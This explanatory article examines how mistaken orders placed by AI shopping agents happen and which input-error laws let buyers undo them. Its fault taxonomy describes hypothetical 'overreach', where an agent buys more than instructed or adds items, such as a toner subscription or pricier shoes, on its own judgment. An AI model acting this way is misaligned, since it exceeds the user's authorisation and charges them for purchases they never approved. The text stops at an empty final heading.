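# Error correction in transactions made by AI agents

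## What can go wrong when an AI agent places an order

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. It can search for a product, fill a cart, enter an address and pay. During 2026 OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Shopify all released or extended tools that let agents buy goods or prepare a purchase. Some of the resulting orders are wrong, and error correction is whatever helps the user notice and stop a wrong order or undo it later. It includes software features, such as a pause before payment, and legal rights, such as those in several statutes that let a person withdraw a mistaken input to an automated system.

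Suppose a user at a small office tells an AI agent to buy 10 boxes of printer paper at $24 each, but the warehouse receives an order for 100. The bill before tax and shipping is $2,400 instead of $240, and 90 unwanted boxes are on their way to the office.

### From the instruction to the delivery

Several parties run the systems that take an order from the user's request to delivery. The agent provider, such as OpenAI, runs the agent. The merchant runs the shop, often on software from a platform such as Shopify. Card networks and other payment firms move the money, and the merchant or its carrier delivers the goods.

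The user describes the order in a sentence, and the agent first has to find the product. On October 13, 2026, Shopify opened a connection called Shop MCP that lets agents search a catalog of more than a billion products and build a cart, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

Next, the agent has to turn the buyer's sentence into data, and a 10 can become 100 at this step. According to Shopify's developer guide *Checkout MCP*, an agent opening a checkout must send a currency, the buyer's contact details, and a product identifier and quantity for each item. In the sample request, the quantity is the number 2. A separate free-text note reads "Buyer wants two sweaters shipped to Brooklyn", but Shopify classes such notes as provisional signals. Judging by the field descriptions, a request with "ten boxes" in the note and 100 in the quantity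 field would be well formed.

The merchant's system returns its own version of the order, listing the title, price and quantity of each item, then shipping, tax and the total. In Shopify's sample, two sweaters at $89 each come to $197.66. This reply is more useful for finding errors than the agent's own summary because it is the merchant's record of what it is about to sell. For the order of paper, it would show a quantity of 100 and a subtotal of $2,400.

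The reply also includes a status. According to Shopify, it indicates that information is missing, that the agent can submit the order, or that the buyer has to finish on the merchant's own site. The merchant's system can attach reasons. Shopify's tools follow the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared set of rules for agents and shops. UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives an example of a checkout with three problems. The agent's side can fix the invalid phone number, but the buyer must choose a delivery time and review the order because of its high value. Whether $2,400 of paper would count as high-value presumably depends on the merchant.

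An agent can easily change an order at this stage, but each update replaces the whole checkout, and anything the agent leaves out is deleted. An agent that only needs to fix the delivery address therefore has to send the quantity again, and could get it wrong.

*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the next step, payment, in OpenAI's new payment service. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then supplies a token, a stand-in number that works like a separate card, with its own expiry date and security code. The merchant charges the token, which bills the real card, and then ships the goods.

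### Four faults with the same result

The confirmation email for 100 boxes looks the same whichever party or program caused the mistake. If anything reveals the cause, it is the quantity at each stage of the order.

| Fault | User types | Agent sends | Merchant's system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent error | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Overreach | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Alteration by the merchant's system | 10 | 10 | 100 |

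An *input error* is a mistake that a person makes when entering something into an automated system. For example, a user who needs 10 of an item for the office accidentally types 100, and the agent orders 100. Comparing the order with the instruction does not expose the mistake, because the two match. Only the user knows that the office needs 10, although a program with access to past orders might flag 100 as unusual.

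An *agent error* is a mistake an agent makes when carrying out a correct instruction. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of a user who types "Buy two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and gets 101 two-packs of food marketed for Dalmatians. The paper order could go wrong similarly if the listing mentions ten reams to a box and the agent multiplies by ten. Proskauer also imagines a user who asks for shares in a company that is not publicly traded. The model makes up a ticker symbol and buys stock in the real company that uses it.

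*Overreach* is an action beyond what the user asked for. For example, an agent asked to buy 10 boxes might read the number correctly but buy 100 because a bulk discount starts at that quantity. Or it might buy the 10 boxes and add a toner subscription.

The numbers in the table do not distinguish agent error from overreach, and real cases can be hard to classify. In another of Proskauer's examples, the user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair from the UK for £250. If the agent overlooked the limit, that is an agent error. If it registered the limit but bought the shoes anyway because they had better reviews, it overreached. Only a record of the agent's steps could show which happened, which is one practical reason for providers to log what an agent did and why. Some cases fit neither label well. For example, a user who wants a hotel in lower Manhattan for a conference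 asks only for one in New York and gets a cheap room in Queens. The instruction was correct but incomplete, and the agent could have asked which part of the city the user meant.

Last, the merchant's system can alter a correct order. For example, the agent requests 10 boxes and the shop's software books 100, perhaps because the shop has entered a case of ten boxes as its unit of sale. It can be unclear whether the merchant's system or the agent made the error. When an agent converts an existing cart into a checkout on Shopify, the server takes the items from the cart and ignores any overlapping fields in the new request. If an old cart held 100 boxes and the agent's request specified 10, the order would be for 100. This is better classed as agent error, because the server applied a published rule that the agent failed to follow.

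These labels matter because different people may be responsible for each kind of error. Proskauer expects disputes to begin between the user and the vendor, since the agent may have bound them to a contract. The user may then try to recover the loss from the agent's developer. A claim against the developer makes some sense if the agent misread 10 as 100, but very little if the user typed 100 by mistake.

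### Who is dealing with whom

In ordinary online shopping, a person types 100 into the quantity box on a merchant's website, and the shop's software accepts the order without any employee looking at it. US law has long called such software an *electronic agent*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts adopted by every state except New York, applies the term to any program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person reviewing the action. The definition is technology-neutral, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out, and it covers a plain web shop's software as well as an AI agent.

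When the user's own AI agent orders from that website, the agent fills in the quantity box or, as in Shopify's case, sends the number straight to the shop's ordering system. The merchant may still have a page that asks the customer to review the order, but the agent reads it instead of the customer. Whether the user sees the 100 before paying depends largely on what the agent provider has built.

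Finally, both sides can use AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a buyer's system dealing with a merchant's system that can negotiate quantity and price. In that setting, 100 might be the outcome of a bargain that no person saw, rather than a slip or a misreading. Walmart already has something close to this arrangement. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Gemini, Google's AI assistant, Walmart's own agent Sparky takes over the basket. The request then passes through two companies' systems, and an error could begin in either.

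Under UETA, a web shop and an AI agent are both electronic agents, so an AI agent ordering from an ordinary website puts an electronic agent on each side. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. "Agent" has a different meaning in agency law, where it refers to a representative who acts for someone else and can be personally liable. Proskauer notes that AI tools are not legal persons and so could not be liable themselves.

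### Before and after commitment

Placing an order includes a step that commits the buyer. In Shopify's system, this happens when the agent calls "complete_checkout", which submits the payment and places the order. Until then, the agent can cancel the checkout with a different call, and the 100 boxes are only a number in a database. Afterward, there is an order and a charge, and the boxes may soon ship.

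Preventing an error means catching it before the order goes through. This takes little effort, but somebody has to look at the right time and see that the number is wrong. Correcting an error afterwards gives the user longer to notice it, and the evidence is harder to miss once the goods arrive. But correction requires the merchant to cancel the order or take the goods back, the card company to reverse the charge, or the law to allow the user to *avoid* the contract, which means cancelling its legal effect. The user can return paper for the price of the freight, but can't take back an email that the agent sent to the wrong client.

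A *correction opportunity* is a real chance to notice and stop or reverse an error, before or after commitment. An email receipt that arrives after a final sale doesn't count, because the user can learn of the error from it but can't use it to fix the error. A *checkpoint* is a point at which the agent stops until a person or another program has reviewed its next action. A *confirmation* is a checkpoint at which the user has to approve or refuse a described action. With a *standing rule*, the user decides in advance whether the agent may take a type of action, must ask first, or must never take it.

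### What agents can buy in late 2026, and when they ask

Most of the new services check with the user before each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), dated November 13, promises a security check every time. The wallet is at first available only to US subscribers of the Pro plan, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI had launched an earlier checkout feature, Instant Checkout, in the fall of 2025 but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Shopify's Shop MCP places no order until the shopper has approved the amount and the payment method. UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) requires the user to finalize the checkout by hand in a trusted interface, unless the system supports payment mandates, which are records of what the user has authorized.

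Google's Universal Cart went live in the US on October 15, in Search and the Gemini app, according to the company's announcement, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). It holds items from several retailers at once. Shoppers either pay inside the cart or move to the store's own site (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Google's roadmap names Canada, Australia and the UK next and leaves out the EU. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that by November 4 Canadians could already use Google Pay inside Google's AI tools to buy from lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants.

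Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, goes further than the others by accepting standing instructions to buy. According to Amazon, a customer can tell it to "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", and it will watch the price and complete the purchase with the customer's default payment method. The customer agrees once, and the purchase may follow much later. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature, the user had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" in advance and then had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Part of the opportunity to correct an error therefore comes after the order is placed. Another Amazon feature, Scheduled Actions, can restock a cart every month but leaves the customer to review the cart and check out. With "Buy For Me", the customer taps a button and Amazon orders the product from another merchant's store.

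Merchants differ in how much they let AI agents do. According to PYMNTS, the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete orders, while Amazon blocks every agent except its own. The retailer Tapestry sells its goods through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use the checkout on its own site. A retailer's fraud filter, tuned to stop automated checkout, may also decline a purchase that the user approved. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI still expects users to delegate more over time and aims to eventually give the agents more control.

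## Laws that let people withdraw an input error

If a buyer types 100 into a merchant's quantity box, the merchant's software receives an order for 100, whatever the buyer meant. Contract law usually holds people to what they communicated. The general law of mistake sometimes releases them, but in some legal systems the mistaken party has to prove that the other side knew, or should have known, of the mistake. A clerk taking the order by phone might question why a small office wants 100 boxes of paper, but a shop's software will process the order unless someone has programmed it to flag large ones. The United Nations (2007), in the explanatory note to its convention on electronic contracts, describes awareness of a mistake as "almost impossible to demonstrate" when the other party uses an automated process.

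The speed of automated transactions makes input errors harder to correct. Two people dealing with each other usually have time to correct a mistake before either acts on it, but an automated shop can ship the goods before the buyer notices the mistake.

From 1999 onward, lawmakers passed narrow rules for input errors. Most of these rules let buyers withdraw an error only if the merchant's system gave them no chance to fix it, so a merchant that offers no such chance bears the risk of the buyer's typing errors.

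### UETA, condition by condition

The earliest of these rules is section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999). The act leaves most contract law unchanged, and its drafters describe it as minimalist and procedural. The right to avoid the effect of an input error is one of the few contract rules they added. Colorado enacted the section almost word for word, and *Effect of change or error* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2002) includes the drafters' official comment.

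Section 10 covers changes and errors in a record that passes between the parties. In the comment's example, a buyer wants 100 widgets. If the buyer orders 100 but the buyer's own computer system turns the number into 1,000, a *change* has occurred. If the buyer types 1,000 by mistake and sends the message before noticing, an *error* has occurred.

Section 10(1) is mainly useful to regular trading partners. Two companies might agree on a security procedure, such as repeating each order back. If one company skips the procedure when following it would have caught the problem, the company that did follow it may avoid the effect of the faulty record. The rule covers both human and machine errors.

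Section 10(2) is the part that helps someone who mistypes an order in a web shop, and it has six conditions.

**An individual must have made the error.** Section 10(2) of UETA gives the right to an "individual", meaning a human being, rather than to a "person", which UETA defines to include corporations. The individual doesn't have to be a consumer, so an office manager who mistypes an order and buys $2,400 of paper seems to qualify. It is unclear from the text whether the manager's employer, which owes the money, can also use the right.

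**The individual was dealing with another person's electronic agent.** The comment gives the example of a customer who orders books through the website of "Bookseller.com". The transaction is automated because the shop's machine took and confirmed the order. If the customer had emailed a salesperson who read and accepted the order, section 10(2) would not apply. Nor does it apply when the merchant's software makes the mistake. The comment calls that a system error and leaves it to the rule on security procedures or to the law of mistake. (Whether a mistake by the buyer's own AI agent counts is a harder question.)

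The right applies only if the electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Merchants can most easily defeat the right by providing that opportunity, usually with a confirmation screen.

**The individual promptly gives notice.** Promptness is measured from when the individual learns of the error, so a buyer who discovers the mistake when a truck arrives with 100 boxes can still be in time. What counts as prompt depends on the circumstances, including how easily the buyer can reach the merchant. The notice has to say both that there was an error and that the buyer did not intend to be bound by the order, so an email reading "I ordered too many, can you help?" might not be enough.

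**The individual must take reasonable steps to return the goods**, or to destroy them if the merchant asks. The individual must also follow the merchant's reasonable instructions, which, according to the comment, keeps the merchant in control of what it sent by mistake. The section does not specify who pays for return shipping.

**The individual has not used the goods or received any benefit or value from them.** The drafters call this the most important requirement where undoing a deal could harm intermediaries. It is also the harshest for buyers of digital goods. Suppose someone means to buy a two-page summary and accidentally orders the full $900 market report. The buyer can return the file but will still know what they read in it. The comment treats "mere access to the information", or the ability to pass it on, as a benefit that rules out withdrawal. On a strict reading, a buyer who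 has downloaded the report but not read it has lost the right to withdraw.

The comment applies the same reasoning to anything that changes in value between receipt and the first chance to return it. Shares are one example. Without this limit, a buyer could wait and claim a typing error only if the price fell.

Because of the ban on benefits, an office that wanted 10 boxes of paper and got 100 risks losing its right to undo the order if it keeps 10 and sends back 90. Section 10(2) lets the buyer avoid the effect of the electronic record, which is the order for 100, but does not let the buyer reduce it to 10. Once the staff start using the paper, the buyer has used part of what the merchant delivered. Unless the merchant agrees to something simpler, the safe course is to leave every box sealed, offer to return all 100 and place a new order.

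### The two confirmations that defeat the right

The official comment describes two ways for a merchant to provide an opportunity for correction. The merchant's system can show a confirmation screen with all the information the buyer initially approved, so that a buyer who sees "Quantity: 100" can go back and change it before the order goes out. Or the system can receive the order and send back a confirmation that the buyer has to accept before the transaction is complete, which lets the buyer correct an error in an order already sent.

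With either in place, section 10(2) no longer applies and other law governs the mistake. The comment doesn't require that the buyer read the screen. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the argument a merchant would make, that a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has "arguably adopted the transaction as final". The comment supports the merchant on this point, at least as far as section 10(2) goes, even though a buyer who never noticed the 100 didn't choose to leave it uncorrected.

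An emailed receipt does not clearly qualify, because in both of the comment's examples the buyer can still stop the order. The merchant would have a better case if the receipt had a working cancel button, because the section covers correcting errors as well as preventing them.

A buyer who loses the right under section 10(2) can still rely on the law of mistake and on any returns policy in the contract. The comment refers to the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, under which a mistaken party can escape a contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party did not bear the risk. A buyer who relies on this rule again faces the problem of proving what a machine's owner had reason to know.

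### Why a merchant cannot write the right away

Merchants often use standard terms to put the risk of mistakes on the customer. Section 10 of UETA prevents this for input errors by barring any agreement that varies the individual's right to withdraw them. The Arizona Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, provides that the parties "shall not agree to vary" these requirements. Stanford Law School concludes that the rule applies even if the terms make the customer responsible for every error.

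The drafters gave two reasons for not making the right waivable. Section 10(2) is meant to push merchants to build safeguards, and they would have little reason to do so if they could disclaim the right in fine print. The drafters also thought the rule was already fair to merchants, because buyers must give notice, return what they received and keep no benefit from it, which prevents windfalls. They advised merchants that dislike the rule to satisfy it by building the safeguards. This is less of a burden than it may sound, since a confirmation screen is cheap.

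Trading partners also cannot agree to change the fallback to the law of mistake, but they can freely change the rule on security procedures.

Some state legislatures have changed UETA's wording. Michigan's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record* applies the right if the electronic agent "did not provide for the prevention or correction of the ...", without the word "opportunity". Vermont's version covers an error made by the individual "or on the part of the individual". It's unclear whether either legislature meant to change the result, but a lawyer with a difficult case would try to use the difference. California's version has the standard text, according to FindLaw's copy, which is current to January 2026. New York is the only state without UETA, but Proskauer points to its separate Electronic Signature Records Act, which gives electronic records the same force as other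 records.

### The UN convention undoes only the mistaken part

In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, which has been in force since March 1, 2013, according to UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. Article 14 closely resembles UETA's rule, and the explanatory note describes the same two kinds of confirmation. But the convention applies only to contracts between parties with places of business in different countries, and it excludes anything bought for personal, family or household purposes. An office that orders paper from a foreign supplier, for example, may be able to use it.

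Article 14 settles whether an employer can withdraw an employee's error, which UETA leaves unclear. The right belongs to the natural person who made the error "or the party on whose behalf that person was acting", so the company can withdraw an order that its office manager mistyped. It must notify the supplier as soon as possible after learning of the error, and must not have used the goods or received any material benefit from them. Unlike UETA, Article 14 does not separately require the company to return the goods, although other law presumably would.

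The larger difference is in what the buyer can undo. Article 14 lets the buyer withdraw only "the portion of the electronic communication in which the input error was made". An office that enters the wrong text for a printed letterhead could perhaps withdraw the text and leave the rest of the order standing. But if it withdraws the quantity from an order for 100 boxes of paper, what remains is an order for an unspecified amount of paper. The explanatory note accepts that this would be too indefinite to form a contract, unless something else in the message fixed the quantity. In *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*, Gabriel (2006) likewise reads the article as letting the buyer withdraw the whole transaction where an error in one part logically invalidates all of it. Gabriel served on the US delegation that helped draft the convention.

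A buyer who orders 100 boxes by mistake still cannot insist on receiving the intended 10. Some delegates wanted a right to *correct* an error, partly because they feared that buyers would claim a typing mistake to escape a bad deal. The drafters rejected this because it would have added costs for the businesses running the systems, had no parallel in paper contracting, and would have forced a supplier to keep its original offer open after the buyer replaced the order. A supplier that quoted a bulk price for 100 boxes, for example, might not want to sell 10 on the same terms.

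The convention also deals with a question of proof that UETA's comment barely addresses. Gabriel distinguishes an input error, where someone accidentally enters something other than what they intended, from an error of judgment, where they enter what they intended but would have decided differently with better information. An office manager whose finger slips on the zero key has made an input error, but Article 14 doesn't cover a manager who overestimates how much paper the office uses, because that is an error of judgment. The merchant's record shows 100 in both cases, so it can't establish which kind of error occurred.

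Under the explanatory note, courts decide whether an input error occurred by considering all the evidence, including the buyer's credibility. The note also says that Article 14 does not require a finding about the sender's intent, but it is hard to see how a court could tell a slip from a bad decision without asking what the buyer meant to type. Past orders would help, since an office that has bought 10 boxes every month for two years could credibly claim that an order for a different quantity was a mistake.

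The convention's protection is weaker than UETA's in one respect, because Article 3 lets the parties exclude the convention or vary any of its provisions. Chong and Chao (2006), in *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*, note that the parties can do this expressly or by implication, but cannot escape mandatory rules of national law. A supplier could therefore disclaim Article 14 in its standard terms, whereas UETA's drafters prevented suppliers from disclaiming its protection in this way.

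### Software licenses, Zambia and Tanzania

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is another US model law, written for deals in software and other digital information. Lord (2007), in *A Primer on Electronic Contracting and Transactions in North Carolina*, counted only two states that had enacted it (Maryland and Virginia), while North Carolina and at least three others had passed laws to stop it from applying to their residents' contracts.

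Its section 214 protects only consumers. In the Maryland version, which appears in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, a consumer is not bound by an unintended message caused by an "electronic error". An error counts only if the consumer had no "reasonable method to detect and correct or avoid" it. The consumer must promptly notify the other party and then deliver or destroy all copies of the information. The consumer loses the protection by using the information, benefiting from it or passing it to a third party.

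Zambia's 2009 act, in ICT Policy Africa's copy, *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009), undoes more than UETA does. When a natural person deals directly with another person's electronic agent and makes a material error, "no agreement shall be formed" if the usual conditions hold: the person had no opportunity to correct the error, gave notice of it, returned what they received and gained no material benefit. This is a strange construction because notice and return happen after the order, so a contract that everyone believed in can later turn out never to have existed. The act also frees a party from terms set through an electronic agent unless a natural person representing that party was able to review them before the agreement. Zambia replaced the act in 2021.

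Tanzania's 2015 statute, in ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Transactions* (2015), requires any interactive system, such as a web shop's software, to let people correct input errors. If the system doesn't, someone who makes an input error may withdraw the communication on conditions much like UETA's. Their notice can state an intention to cancel either the contract or just the input error, so the buyer seems to have some choice about how much to undo. A buyer who has paid is entitled to a full refund within 30 days of cancellation. The refund clause refers to a right under subsection (1), although the right to withdraw is in subsection (3). This looks like a drafting error, but a merchant might try to exploit it.

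The delegates who drafted the UN convention had considered a duty like Tanzania's to offer a correction step, but decided against it. They thought offering one might well be good business practice, but that they could not set penalties in the convention that would suit every country. So they gave the buyer a remedy and let merchants skip the correction step at their own risk.

### The EU imposes a duty, and the UK adds a remedy

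Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) requires member states to ensure that online service providers give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" to identify and correct input errors before placing an order. Article 10 requires providers to tell customers beforehand what those means are. Businesses can agree to waive both duties when dealing with each other, but consumers cannot waive them. Neither duty applies to contracts made entirely by email or similar individual messages.

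The directive gives the buyer no right to withdraw. Article 20 leaves the penalties to each member state, so the consequences of a missing correction step depend on national law. According to the United Nations note, some countries that require a correction step fine merchants who omit it, while others let the customer rescind the contract or give a consumer more time to cancel.

The UK chose rescission when it implemented the directive, and kept the rule after leaving the EU. Under regulation 15 of *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002*, a customer may rescind the contract if the provider did not make the required means of correction available. The provider can ask a court to order otherwise.

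The UK's text is much more generous to buyers than UETA's. It sets no deadline for notice, doesn't require buyers to return the goods, and lets them rescind after using them. It also doesn't require the buyer to have made an error. Read literally, it would let a buyer who ordered the right quantity rescind because the site lacked a way to correct a wrong one. A court would presumably use its power to stop the most opportunistic claims, and general contract law would normally require a buyer who rescinds to return the goods.

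The right extends beyond consumers, because the 2002 regulations define the recipient of a service as anyone who uses it "for professional ends or otherwise". The Society for Computers and Law's *Comments on the Draft Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002* (2002) objected that an open-ended right to cancel would give businesses more than consumers had under the distance-selling rules, in some cases for "entirely technical breaches". The society's members suggested a limit of about three months, but the final regulations contain no such limit.

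For the correction duty, the UK regulations define the "order" as the customer's contractual offer, so the customer must have a chance to correct errors before making that offer. A cancel button that appears only afterward might satisfy UETA but wouldn't meet the UK duty.

| Law | Who may withdraw | What triggers the right | What must go back | What the buyer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10(2) | An individual | An error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, with no opportunity to prevent or correct it | Everything received; the merchant may ask the buyer to destroy it instead | The effect of the whole mistaken record |
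| UN convention, Article 14 | A natural person or the party that person acted for, in cross-border business deals | An input error, with no opportunity to correct it | No return duty in the article, but the buyer must not have benefited | The mistaken part; in practice the whole order if that part was essential |
| UCITA, section 214 | A consumer | An unintended message, with no reasonable method to detect and correct or avoid the error | All copies of the information, delivered or destroyed | The whole message |
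| Zambia, 2009 act (since replaced) | A natural person dealing directly with an electronic agent | A material error, with no opportunity to prevent or correct it | Anything received, or destroyed on instruction | The whole agreement, which never forms |
| Tanzania, 2015 act | A person | An input error, with no opportunity to correct it | Goods or services received, or destroyed on instruction | The communication containing the error |
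| EU directive, Article 11 | Depends on national law | The directive sets a duty to provide means of correction, but no right to withdraw | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| UK 2002 regulations | Any customer, including a business that has not agreed otherwise | No compliant means to identify and correct input errors | No return duty in the regulations | The whole contract, unless a court orders otherwise |

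### Court decisions are hard to find

Five web searches found no US decisions applying section 10(2) of UETA. The searches did not cover courts in the EU, the UK or Africa, and web searches can miss rulings in subscription databases. But UETA dates from 1999, and if buyers had often litigated the rule, the searches would probably have found some sign of it.

The lack of court cases has plausible explanations. Most web shops have a cart and a review page, which are usually enough to rule out the right to withdraw. Where a shop has neither, the sums are often small, and many merchants would rather accept a return than argue about a typing error.

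The online mistakes that reach court tend to be the seller's. *Oops! The Legal Consequences of and Solutions to Online Pricing Errors* (Groebner, 2004) describes how thousands of customers can order at a wrong price before a retailer notices. The retailer must then absorb the loss or try to escape the contracts through the doctrine of unilateral mistake. Section 10(2) wouldn't help the retailer, because it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine.

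German courts have disagreed about mistaken online prices. WilmerHale's *Are Sellers Bound by Mistakes in Online Advertisements?* contrasts the approaches of courts in Frankfurt and Cologne. The Cologne court compared a wrong price online to a wrong price tag in a shop window. It reasoned that if a salesperson accepts the customer's offer at the displayed price, the seller has made no error that would let it void the acceptance.

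The closest case on a missing entry comes from English public procurement. Mills & Reeve reports on a bidder that submitted a tender without any figures and wanted to supply them later. The court held that the authority had no duty to allow this, and that allowing it would probably have breached the principle of equal treatment. The ruling has little bearing on shopping, where a buyer who corrects an error gains no advantage over competing bidders.

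Without court decisions on the input-error rules, judges must interpret "opportunity" in section 10(2) from the text and the drafters' comment. Courts often find official comments persuasive, but judges faced with an unusual checkout page would have to work out much of the answer for themselves.

### Must the correction step work, or only exist?

Under UETA, the UN convention and the two African acts, the right to withdraw an input error depends on whether the system provided an opportunity to correct it. None of them sets a standard for how good that opportunity has to be. UETA's comment comes closest, since it describes a confirmation screen that shows all the information the buyer initially approved. A page that displayed only the total price, without the quantity, would fit that description poorly. But if the page shows the quantity somewhere, the comment sets no requirement for how many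 buyers notice it. Michigan's wording might support a stricter reading, under which a system does not "provide for" correction if its correction step rarely corrects anything, but the opposite reading is equally plausible.

UCITA's standard, a "reasonable method to detect and correct or avoid" an error, is somewhat stricter. It would be hard to defend a method as reasonable if most people could not use it to detect a wrong number.

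Only the EU and UK texts use the word "effective". Suppose a checkout page shows "Qty 100" in pale gray type below a large advertisement, next to a working edit button. Under UETA, the merchant can argue that the page gave the buyer an opportunity to correct the error. Under regulation 11 of the UK's 2002 regulations, the merchant would have to argue that the page was an appropriate, effective and accessible means of both identifying and correcting the error. That argument is weaker for identifying the error, because the edit button only helps a buyer who has already noticed the 100.

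Even so, neither text defines "effective" or sets a minimum share of errors that buyers must catch. A merchant could argue that the word describes the technology, so a page is effective if it displays the order accurately and saves any changes. A customer could answer that this makes "effective" nearly redundant, since no one could correct an error with a broken edit button. The customer's argument seems stronger. If a court agreed, evidence that people approve confirmations without reading them could count against a merchant in the EU or the UK, but it might make no difference under UETA.

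## Whether the right to withdraw covers an order placed by an AI agent

The input-error rules are written for a person who enters an order into a merchant's system. An AI agent that places the order for the person can make its own mistakes. UETA's right to withdraw probably doesn't cover those mistakes, although two commentaries on shopping agents suggest that it does. The right may cover a user who gives the agent a wrong number. Otherwise, the user has to rely on an error-checking procedure agreed with the merchant, the law of mistake, or a claim against the agent's provider.

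### Why the order counts as the user's

*Attribution* is the rule that treats an automated system's action as a person's. Without it, an office that received 100 boxes of paper could deny ordering them and blame the software.

UETA rules out that reply. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. In their comment, the drafters at the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, which they regard as a tool. For example, if a computer is programmed to order goods when inventory data meet certain conditions, they attribute the purchase order to the person who uses the computer. In their comment on section 14, they also reject the objection that nobody intended a contract formed by two electronic agents without human review, because they think the intention comes from programming and using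 the machine.

This explanation fits a company that programs its own ordering system better than it fits someone who uses an AI agent built by another firm. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that programs its tool to buy from a preferred partner even when the partner's offer is poor value for the user. The developer and the user then have different intentions, though Proskauer doubts that such a mild conflict would shift liability to the developer. The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers electronic records in interstate commerce, leaves more room for argument because it recognizes a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

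UETA's drafters foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote in 1999 that courts might interpret "electronic agent" to take account of such abilities. This gives courts a reason to apply the act to AI agents, but no obvious reason to release people from the orders their agents place.

Attribution makes the order for 100 boxes the office's order, but it does not determine whether the office can withdraw it. Under section 9, the effect of a record depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, including the right to withdraw an input error.

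### The argument that users can withdraw an agent's mistake

In the Stanford Law School article, Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) of UETA as letting the customer reverse a mistaken purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error, so they advise providers to let customers review each purchase before it becomes final. They call the law in this area "largely untested" and ask whether any purchase by an agent could be final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long that chance would have to last.

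The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section similarly. It concludes that individuals who had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error may avoid transactions made by shopping agents, "even if the user made the error". It recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, partly to reduce the risk that users will cancel.

Adding confirmations is sensible whatever section 10(2) means, since a confirmation can stop a wrong order and gives the provider evidence of what the user approved. As an interpretation of the statute, though, this reading is problematic because it makes the AI agent's provider responsible for offering a chance to correct the error, while the seller loses the sale if the provider doesn't. Under section 10(2), the buyer notifies the person who received the mistaken record and returns the goods to that person. If an office uses OpenAI's agent to order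 paper, that person is the paper merchant, who would have to take back 100 boxes because OpenAI's product lacked a confirmation screen.

The reading works better when the seller also runs the agent. A customer who orders Amazon's own goods through Alexa for Shopping is dealing with Amazon's electronic agent. If the customer types 100 by mistake and the assistant offers no chance to correct it, section 10(2) applies almost as it would to a web form, and Amazon itself could have added a correction step.

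### Why the official comment points the other way

The Future of Privacy Forum's phrase "even if the user made the error" implies that the right to withdraw covers other errors and extends as far as the user's own. The official comment, however, limits section 10(2) to "human error on the part of an individual" and excludes system errors by the electronic agent.

A user could fairly object that the exclusion is about the merchant's electronic agent, because the section mentions no other. But a buyer's AI agent that is told to buy 10 boxes and orders 100 has done much the same as the buyer's computer system in the comment's widget example, which inflates the order. The drafters classify the inflated order in that example as a change rather than an error, and section 10(2) gives a right to withdraw only for errors.

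A cleverer argument for the user starts from attribution. If the agent's acts are legally the user's acts, perhaps the agent's errors are also the user's errors, and the user can withdraw them. The argument has some appeal because it seems unfair to hold users to their agent's order while denying them the protection they would have had if they had typed it themselves. But section 9 attributes acts to a "person", which includes a company, whereas section 10(2) protects an "individual" who made an error. That wording is hard to extend to a misreading by software, especially given the drafters' reference to human error. The argument is most likely to succeed under Vermont's version, which also covers errors "on the part of the individual".

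Section 10 also covers only changes and errors in transmissions between the parties. If the agent misreads "10 boxes" before it contacts the merchant, a court might find that the mistake happened too early for any part of the section to apply. The result would be similar, because the drafters leave mistakes made outside transmission to the law of mistake.

Proskauer's commentary is more cautious than the other two, suggesting only that section 10 "may be relevant" to misunderstood prompts and hallucinations (things the model makes up). That caution seems about right. A court could still adopt the broader reading to protect consumers, but it would have to justify departing from much of the comment.

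### The four faults in the order for paper

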